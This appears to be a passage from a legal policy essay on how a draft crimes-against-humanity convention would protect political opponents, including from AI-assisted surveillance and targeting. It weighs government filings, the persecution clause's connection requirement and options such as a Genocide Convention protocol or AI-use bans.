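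- States would have to punish anyone who assists a crime, and the draft does not require that the helper act for the purpose of facilitating it.

The new treaty's duty to prevent would remove the Genocide Convention's distinction between a register of an ethnic minority and a register of opposition voters. Human Rights Watch, in a brief written with a Columbia Law School project, wants the treaty to adopt the standards that international courts have developed for preventing genocide. Either register could then trigger the duty if it showed a serious risk of atrocities.

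The draft's rule on civilian superiors would end the Rome Statute's leniency towards a minister who never reads the arrest reports that a targeting system generates. Amnesty International's *30-Point Programme* (2026) urges governments to adopt the rule as it stands.

### What governments asked for

None of the six filings in the table would remove the word "political" from the persecution clause, as far as the texts and Raman's account of them show.

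| Government | Change most relevant to political opponents | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty to persecution | A state could join without any duty to punish political persecution as such |
| Iran | Requires an attack to be widespread and systematic, instead of one or the other | The treaty might not cover the organised destruction of a small party |
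| China | Denies states any right under the treaty to exercise jurisdiction in another's territory | Investigators would need the consent of the government they were investigating |
| Egypt | Affirms in the preamble that national jurisdiction stops at the border | Courts might hesitate to try crimes committed abroad |
| Poland | Deletes the connection requirement and adds "beliefs and opinions" | Prosecutors could charge persecution without proving another crime |
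| Nordic countries | Delete the connection requirement and create a committee of experts | The same, with outside scrutiny of governments |

Russia's *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity* makes murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, imprisonment, torture and sexual violence compulsory parts of the definition, and persecution, enforced disappearance and apartheid optional. Russia would also drop gender and the open-ended "other grounds" from the persecution clause, but keep its link to one of the compulsory crimes. These changes are cuts to the definition, although Raman writes that only China and Brazil cut anything from it.

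Russia's version would still cover a government that murdered or jailed its opponents, because those acts are on the compulsory list. But a party could treat a campaign against opponents as a series of murders and ignore the reason for them. The draft can cover surveillance only as persecution, so the treaty would not cover it for any state that declined the option of including persecution.

Iran would change the general test for crimes against humanity from a "widespread or systematic" attack to a "widespread and systematic" one. David Nersessian's concern about groups shows why that matters. If a government methodically killed all 300 members of a small party, the attack would be systematic, but a judge might not find it widespread. Iran would also make certain economic sanctions a crime against humanity, which it could not expect the United States or the EU to accept.

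The other objections concern sovereignty. In January 2026 China complained of "repeated political manipulation" of crimes against humanity and said that some states used the subject as a cover for interference and armed aggression. Raman reports that China's filing adds articles on sovereign equality and non-interference, and removes or narrows the catch-all category of other inhumane acts. Egypt's main objection is also about who may judge. As Raman describes them, neither government's changes concern political persecution.

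Poland and the five Nordic countries (2026) would delete the requirement that persecution be connected to other crimes. Poland's reason is that the Allies included this connection in 1945 because they had decided not to try the Nazis for persecution before the war, a decision that Poland and Czechoslovakia opposed at the time. The Nordic countries rely on customary law and cite the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2000 ruling.

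These governments' changes to the definition do not mention AI, surveillance or digital means. Nor does Raman's survey of the acts that governments wanted to add, such as forced marriage, the slave trade, starvation and gender apartheid. This matters less than it may seem, because the definition covers persecution by any method, as it covers murder by any weapon. A clause naming AI might encourage defence lawyers to argue that the definition excludes older software. Rules about particular systems fit better in the article on prevention, which already calls for legislative and administrative measures.

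Russia has proposed that states punish preparation for a crime against humanity, including making or adapting tools for it. This would cover targeting software at an earlier stage than any other proposal would. An official who ordered a model to choose opponents for execution could be guilty before anyone had died. Nothing in the filing suggests that Russia had surveillance in mind. A government could also use an offence this broad to charge its critics with preparing an attack, so the offence would need a strict test of intent.

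### Should persecution stand alone?

*Persecution as a Crime Against Humanity* (2026), by a Study Group of the American Branch of the International Law Association, makes the most detailed case against the connection requirement. It argues that the Nuremberg link addressed concerns about retroactive law and national sovereignty that no longer apply, and that the version in the Rome Statute was a compromise over the ICC's jurisdiction. A treaty for national courts does not need the same limit. Besides Germany, the group lists at least 25 countries whose laws punish persecution without a link to another crime, including France, Hungary, Senegal and Burundi.

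Several governments took this view before the present round. In 2019 Chile warned the International Law Commission that keeping the link might imply that severe persecution was not serious enough to be a crime by itself. Uruguay, whose delegate had voted against protecting political groups in 1948, urged deleting the link. Brazil, another opponent in 1948, has since suggested making persecution a stand-alone crime.

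The ABILA Study Group also argues that the link makes states wait too long. It gives the example of the Nazis, who organised boycotts of Jewish businesses in 1933 and stripped Jews of citizenship in 1935, years before the mass deportations. It also cites Afghanistan, where the Taliban's decrees bar women from education and work. The group says such decrees would probably fall outside the draft without evidence of another listed crime.

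The argument is weaker for violent governments than for those that suppress opposition gradually. Political opponents were already in Dachau in 1933, so prosecutors could have linked their persecution to unlawful imprisonment from that first year. In July 2025, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for two Taliban leaders after linking the persecution to murder, imprisonment, torture and other crimes. The requirement to link persecution to another crime most benefits a government that can make opposition impossible without jailing many people, and software makes it easier to do so.

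Suppose the police watch the 585,000 people whom a model has flagged as opponents. They arrest nobody, but the government bars 20,000 of them from public employment and from buying train tickets. The draft as it stands would probably not cover this, because there is no other crime to connect it to. If drafters deleted the requirement, a prosecutor would still have to prove that:

1. the bans severely deprived people of fundamental rights, contrary to international law;
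2. officials chose the victims for their politics;
3. the bans were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which repeated persecution under a state policy could be;
4. the accused knew of that attack.

The 20,000 might well meet this test, especially if judges considered the loss of work and travel together. The other 565,000, whom the police only watched, probably would not unless the surveillance had damaged their lives comparably. Deleting the requirement would therefore extend the international crime to tracking that has serious consequences but stops short of prison, without covering every watch list.

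This also addresses much of the worry at the Rome conference that stand-alone persecution would cover every discriminatory law. A law that favours ruling party members for promotion is unjust, but it is unlikely to be a severe deprivation of fundamental rights or part of an attack on civilians. The worry is more reasonable where courts do not apply these limits carefully.

### Five ways to protect political opponents

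Governments could protect political opponents in several ways at once, since a ban on certain software does not prevent anyone from also punishing persecution.

| Option | Stage of targeting it reaches | Chance of ratification | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the Genocide Convention to add political groups | Action, if the aim is to destroy the group | Poor | High: a very grave charge against a defeated party |
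| Add an optional protocol to the Convention | The same | Fair among willing states, poor among likely offenders | High, but only in states that join |
| Keep political persecution in the new treaty, with the connection requirement | Action, and earlier stages linked to it | Good: the draft already includes it | Moderate |
| Keep it and drop the requirement | Severe tracking by itself, as well as action | Fair | Somewhat higher |
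| Ban specified uses of AI | Identification and tracking | Good in Europe, poor where the need is greatest | Low for false charges, high for exemptions |

Amending the Genocide Convention would have little advantage over adding a protocol. Article XVI lets any party request a revision, but a changed definition, like a protocol, would bind only the states that accepted it. Governments could also use the revision to weaken other articles. A protocol would leave the Convention unchanged, an advantage Benjamin Whitaker noted in 1985. Either instrument would still require proof of intent to destroy the group, so neither would apply to a government that only monitored or jailed its opponents.

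A new persecution clause would do more, because prosecutors would not have to prove that intent. It could also do harm if a court like Bangladesh's tribunal applied it. Without the connection requirement, prosecutors there could bring the charge without showing a killing or unlawful detention.

The draft contains some protection against this. According to the Nordic countries, it would not oblige a state to extradite someone if there were substantial grounds to believe that the request was made for reasons such as political opinion. The Nordic countries also insist that the death penalty can never be an "appropriate" penalty under the treaty, but the draft does not say so explicitly. Ruling out the death penalty in the article on penalties would reduce the damage that an unfair court could do.

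A ban on particular AI uses would apply earlier than the other options and could be breached before anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act shows that governments can agree on such a ban, but also that they tend to exempt national security, the purpose that a government tracking its critics is most likely to claim. A ban would also become outdated sooner than a criminal definition. It works better as a supplement to the new treaty, perhaps through national laws that carry out the duty to prevent, than as a replacement for it.

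### Does a rule about conduct escape the permanence problem?

Lemkin's objection that political groups lack permanence concerns which kinds of group the law should protect. It applies to an amendment or protocol adding political groups to the Convention, since a court would have to decide whether a party or movement was a group that someone could intend to destroy. It does not apply to a ban on using software to infer people's politics from their faces, because that ban is defined by what the operator does.

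Most crimes against humanity work the same way. If police kill everyone with a score above 0.8, it does not matter that the victims have nothing in common or that the list changes every night.

The crime of persecution only partly avoids the problem, because the draft requires an "identifiable group or collectivity" and defines the crime in terms of the group's "identity". That wording fits a political party better than it fits 585,000 strangers whom a model has marked as disloyal. Human Rights Watch and Poland both want the definition to cover deprivation "by reason of the beliefs and opinions or identity of the group or collectivity". Poland explains that the change should protect a person's opinions whether or not they belong to a party.

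The aim is right, but the wording may not achieve it. The beliefs and opinions are still those "of the group", so a defence lawyer could argue that the wording does not cover a lone critic whose views no group shares. The proposal also leaves out people the government mistakes for opponents, and the Cambodian appeal judges held in Duch's case that such people are not victims of persecution. Drafters could settle both points by referring to a person's actual or perceived political opinion. Neither Poland nor Human Rights Watch proposes this, and the ABILA Study Group's own suggested text does not include it.

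A rule based only on conduct has a drawback, because a conviction would not be for destroying a movement, as it would be under Nersessian's separate crime. But his crime would require a definition of a political group, which is the difficulty a conduct rule avoids. A drafter who wants to protect people whom software has sorted into a category should prefer the conduct rule.

### When does narrowing a text buy support?

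Lemkin's other argument was that a treaty fails if too many governments reject it. Whether that matters depends partly on which governments need to join the treaty. Under Article VI of the Genocide Convention, suspects face trial in the country where the crime took place or before an international court with jurisdiction. In 1948 no such court existed, so the Convention could do little about a government that refused to join and then destroyed a group at home.

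The draft convention relies less on the offending state. If a police chief who ran a campaign against opponents travels to a country that has joined, that country must prosecute or extradite him, even if his own government is not a party. His victims therefore benefit when countries he visits, banks in or retires to ratify the treaty. The draft does not change any immunity that serving ministers may have in foreign courts.

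This explains why the most wary governments concentrate on jurisdiction. Iran proposes text under which a state "may", instead of must, give its courts jurisdiction over a suspect who is merely present in its territory. Russia would make that jurisdiction subject to national law. It would also require a state holding a suspect wanted by several countries to consider first the request from the country where the crime took place or from the suspect's own country. A police chief arrested abroad could then be sent home to the government he had served. These changes would hurt political victims more than many changes to the list of grounds would.

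Raman has a different explanation for why governments, across all the filings, added crimes freely but mostly avoided oversight. She thinks the two are connected. The treaty has no court of its own, so a longer list of crimes mainly gives each state's own prosecutors more offences to charge, while a monitoring body would make the state answer to outsiders. Only Portugal and the Nordic countries drafted provisions for such a body. The Nordic version is a committee of 18 independent experts that would review each party every four years and could hold confidential inquiries.

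Her finding about oversight is convincing, but governments have more to lose from adding crimes than she suggests. A foreign court might try a state's officials for any crime on the compulsory list. If the list posed no risk to governments, Russia would have had no reason to make persecution optional. Venezuela and the Dominican Republic opposed protecting political groups in 1948 out of the same fear of outside judgment.

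Nothing in the objectors' filings suggests that removing "political" would satisfy anyone. A government that objects to foreign courts will object just as much if those courts can try only ethnic persecution. But the filings are weak evidence, because most states have not filed anything this time and the World Jewish Congress warned in 1947 that governments would hide their dislike of protecting political groups. Delegates removed those groups from the Genocide Convention only ten days before the General Assembly adopted it, so supporters should expect the real bargaining in 2029.

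The 1948 bargain is a poor model for winning members through concessions, since the United States agreed to drop political groups without a firm promise in return and the Soviet Union abstained anyway. A concession is worth more if the objecting government names the clause that prevents it from joining and commits to joining if that clause is removed. Even then, drafters should ask whether its membership would help victims enough to make up for losing the clause.

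Delegates can also adopt a text without everyone's agreement. The Sixth Committee normally works by consensus, which Human Rights Watch blames for years of delay. Resolution 79/122 provisionally applies the General Assembly's rules to the conference, and those rules allow votes. The prospect of a vote, which Mexico raised in 2022, got the process moving. A vote does not settle Lemkin's worry about ratification, but it prevents one government from using the need for unanimity to remove a clause that most delegations support.

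In January 2026, Christine Ryan, Richard Dicker and Akshaya Kumar made a broader case against early concessions, which Raman quotes. They called it "premature minimalism" to propose only what nearly every state would accept, and warned that this "risks pointless concessions and irreparably weakening the text". They argue that a negotiator who starts with the compromise will end up with less. The filings support this to some extent, since Russia and Iran asked for what they wanted regardless of what the treaty's supporters did.

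There are serious arguments for a modest text. Many states have already copied the Rome Statute's definition into their laws, and a second definition could lead courts to apply different tests to the same acts. Israel argued in its filing that making the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction compulsory would discourage states from joining. The draft also sets only a minimum, so countries can punish persecution without the connection requirement, as Germany does.

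That last point is true but incomplete. A state that follows the minimum would have no duty under the treaty to extradite someone wanted in Germany for stand-alone persecution. That person could live safely in that state, as Mengistu did in Zimbabwe. Supporters also risk little by asking for deletion at this stage, because if they lose the vote they still have the draft. The danger would come later if they gave up something already in the draft, such as the compulsory status of persecution, to win the deletion or a monitoring body.

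Postponing a difficult subject is risky too, since governments never wrote the additional convention that Iran's delegate, Abdoh, had in mind in 1948. Portugal now proposes to leave the composition and methods of its monitoring committee to an optional protocol, which states would conclude only after the treaty takes effect. Raman expects a monitoring body, if there is one, to be created this way. Setting a deadline in the treaty for negotiating the protocol would give it a better chance than Abdoh's convention had.

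A compromise on the connection requirement could repeat the 1948 exclusion of political groups in a less obvious form. The ABILA Study Group notes that the Swiss criminal code keeps the requirement but waives it for persecution aimed at the systematic oppression or domination of an ethnic group. Delegates may find this exception attractive in 2029. If they copied it without adding political opponents, a government could be guilty of persecution for stripping an ethnic minority of its rights, but not for doing the same to its critics unless it also jailed or killed some of them.
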